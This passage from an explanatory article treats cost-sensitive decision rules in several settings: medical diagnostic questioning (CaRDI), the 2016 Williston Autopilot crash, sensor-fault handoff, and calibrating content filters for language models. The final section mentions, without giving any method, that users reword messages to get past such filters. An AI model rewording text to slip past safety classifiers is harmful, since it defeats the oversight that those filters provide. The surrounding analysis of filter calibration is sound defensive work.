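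The researchers tested CaRDI on 490 patient records from DDXPlus, a dataset covering 49 possible diseases. The program started with the patient's age, sex and one symptom or other finding, and could ask up to ten questions. The table shows the results when the researchers removed parts of the method.

| Version | Average loss | Omission of severe diseases | Correct leading diagnosis | Questions |
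|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.059 | 29.9 | 96.4% | 3.6 |
| Questions chosen by entropy | 0.075 | 39.0 | 96.6% | 4.0 |
| No conformal margin | 0.073 | 36.0 | 96.1% | 3.3 |
| No separate probabilities for the list | 0.177 | 49.4 | 95.4% | 3.4 |

With everything else unchanged, choosing questions by expected loss instead of entropy reduced the average loss by 21.5%, with fewer questions and practically the same accuracy. In another test, the program could ask only one question and had to list exactly five diseases. Choosing the question by expected loss raised accuracy by three percentage points over 980 cases, although the average entropy after the answer was almost identical. The two criteria therefore led to different decisions even when they left almost the same uncertainty.

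The conformal margin reduced the share of patients whose actual loss exceeded the program's estimate from 37% to 7%. Without the margin, the program also stopped asking too early because it underestimated the harm of stopping.

The comparison with other programs is less convincing. CaRDI's average loss was about 0.06, against about 0.40 for the best competitor, ACTMED, but CaRDI listed 15.2 diseases on average and ACTMED listed 3.8. When both had to list three, CaRDI's loss was only about 13% lower. The loss does not penalize long lists, so a program could avoid omissions by naming all 49 diseases. The severity-controlled medication lists have the same weakness. CaRDI was also more accurate, at about 96% against 87% for the most accurate competitor, probably because of its statistical model of diseases and symptoms. Its way of choosing questions does not explain the lead, since the version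 that used entropy was just as accurate.

Doubling the weight on severe diseases had a modest effect of its own, lowering their contribution to the omission score by 8.5% compared with equal weights. A weight of two is much smaller than the 50 to 1 ratio in the running example, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their weights only approximate clinical harm. The patients' answers also came from records or a simulation. Real patients may misunderstand a question or forget a symptom, which would make both the probabilities and the margin less reliable.

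### The Williston crash

Several papers on uncertainty cite a fatal crash in 2016 as an example of a high-cost misclassification. On 7 May that year, a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the driver, while the car's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was controlling its speed and steering. According to Tesla's account, which the Cars.com article *Tesla Autopilot Crash Probe Report Released* repeats, the system failed to make out the white trailer against a "brightly lit sky", and this has since been retold as a network mistaking a truck for the sky.

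The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, examined whether the car had a defect, and its official findings are different. Its *Investigation* (2017) explains that automatic braking required both the camera and the radar to detect a vehicle ahead. The camera's software recognised vehicles from a large set of images of their rear ends, so the side of a trailer was not a valid target. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, but the truck was crossing the car's path.

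The system therefore could not recognise this kind of obstacle, regardless of the sky's colour. NHTSA concluded that braking for crossing traffic was beyond the system's expected capabilities. None of the dozen manufacturers it asked said that their braking systems up to model year 2016 were designed for such collisions. In track tests, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a crossing vehicle. NHTSA found no defect but added that closing the investigation did not prove there was none.

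The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) gives the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention because he relied too much on the automation. It adds that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against.

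The crash is thus a better example of an input from a class missing in training than of a classifier that needed a cost matrix. A detector for unfamiliar objects might have given a warning, but real obstacles are rare, so most of its alarms would probably be false. NHTSA notes that designers of these systems try to avoid braking for no reason.

The crash also shows that a rule for handing difficult cases to a person has to account for the chance that the person is not ready. NHTSA calculated that the trailer should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds. At 74 miles per hour, the car covers about 230 metres in that time, so an attentive driver could have reacted. But Autopilot checked his attention mainly by sensing his hands on the wheel, and if he ignored its first visual alert, 30 seconds passed before it slowed the car.

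### Faulty sensors and the choice to hand off

When a sensor fails, a system can accept its own classification, ask for new data or pass the case to someone else. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Counterfactual Sensor Selection and Safety-Gated Recognition for Autonomous Sensing Agents*, put these options on one cost scale. A wrong answer costs 1, requesting a sensor again costs 0.10 and a handoff costs 0.30. This is Chow's rule with one more option. If r is the estimated probability of an error and b is the amount by which a restored sensor should reduce it, the system compares

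- accepting, at an expected cost of r
- requesting the sensor, at r − b + 0.10 (with r − b kept between 0 and 1)
- handing off, at 0.30.

| Probability of error | Expected reduction | Accept | Request | Hand off | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 points | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.30 | Accept |
| 25% | 20 points | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.30 | Request |
| 25% | 5 points | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Accept |
| 60% | 10 points | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Hand off |

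The second and third rows have the same uncertainty but lead to different decisions, because new data would help in only one of them.

The researchers tested the method mainly on data from motion sensors worn by eight people doing warehouse work, and did not test it on driving. The task was to recognise seven activities, such as walking or pushing a cart. They used four people for training, two for fitting the decision rule and two for testing. To simulate faults, they removed, delayed or interrupted a sensor's signal, or added noise to it. For the two people used to fit the decision rule, they then restored each sensor in turn and recorded whether this corrected the answer, left it unchanged or made it wrong. They trained a regression model on these results to predict b.

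The table gives the results over seven simulated faults.

| Policy | Errors among accepted cases | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 33.0% | 0.330 |
| Always hand off | none accepted | 0.300 |
| Same number of each action, chosen at random | 32.9% | 0.319 |
| Threshold on sensor quality | 26.6% | 0.295 |
| Threshold on confidence | 14.7% | 0.250 |
| Full method | 13.8% | 0.240 |
| Best possible choice in hindsight | not reported | 0.074 |

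The costs of always accepting and always handing off follow directly from the cost scale. The paper's main claim is that the full method cost 24.7% less than random choices, but random choices cost more than handing off every case. Compared with handing off every case, the full method reduced the cost by 0.060 per case, and a plain confidence threshold reduced it by 0.050.

The option to request a sensor added very little. When the researchers raised the cost of a request to 0.20 or more, the system stopped making requests, yet the average cost stayed at 0.242 or less. Handoffs matter much more, since the full method handed off 57% of cases at 0.30 each, which accounts for about 0.17 of its total cost of 0.24. The cost of a handoff is the same whatever happens next, as if the person who takes over never made a mistake, and the Williston crash makes that assumption doubtful for driving.

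The average also does not show a severe failure in some classes. Every case of standing that the system accepted directly was mislabelled, as were 78% of the accepted cases of one type of handling. The system limited errors in these classes by passing most cases on, not by recognising when its label was right. The rule also gives every error a cost of 1, so a harmless confusion counts as much as a dangerous one. Replacing r with the expected cost of the best label would fix this without changing the rest of the method.

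Real faults may be harder to manage, because Guo, Zhou and colleagues used the same types and severities of fault for tuning and testing, and told the system how badly each sensor was affected. In a second test, on sensors in a wind-turbine blade, the error rate among accepted cases fell from 20.1% to 8.0%. All the data in that test came from one lightning strike, so it shows little about other events.

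### Screening text

Companies that run language models often use a classifier to screen users' messages and the model's replies. As in cancer screening, the classifier can make two kinds of error, blocking a harmless message or letting a harmful one through. How well a score threshold works depends on how common harmful messages are.

If letting a harmful message through costs 50 and blocking a harmless one costs 1, the filter should block a message when its probability of being harmful is above 1/51 (about 2%), as in the running example. Suppose the developer calibrated the filter on a test set in which half of the messages were harmful, but only one in 1,000 is harmful in use. By the prevalence formula, the filter's odds are 999 times too high. A score of 95% then corresponds to a true probability of 1.9%, just below the threshold, so the filter should let the message through. A developer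 who applied the threshold to the raw scores would block many harmless messages.

Human review requires even more accurate calibration. With the earlier referral cost of 0.3 and a reviewer who is always right, the range for referral is again 0.6% to 70%, which corresponds to uncorrected scores of about 86% to 99.96%. The choice between reviewing a message and blocking it therefore depends on a tiny difference at the top of the uncorrected scale, where a few wrong labels in the calibration data can change the result.

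The prevalence formula is also unreliable if the test set consists of clear-cut examples unlike real messages, some of which users deliberately reword to get past a filter. A company can check its filter by labelling a random sample of real messages, including those that passed. But such a sample will contain few misses. If one message in 1,000 is harmful and the filter catches 90% of those, a sample of 10,000 will contain about one miss. One threshold is also unlikely to suit every kind of content, because a mild insult does much less harm than instructions for a weapon. A cost matrix with a row for each kind would let the filter block weapon instructions at a much lower probability than mild insults.
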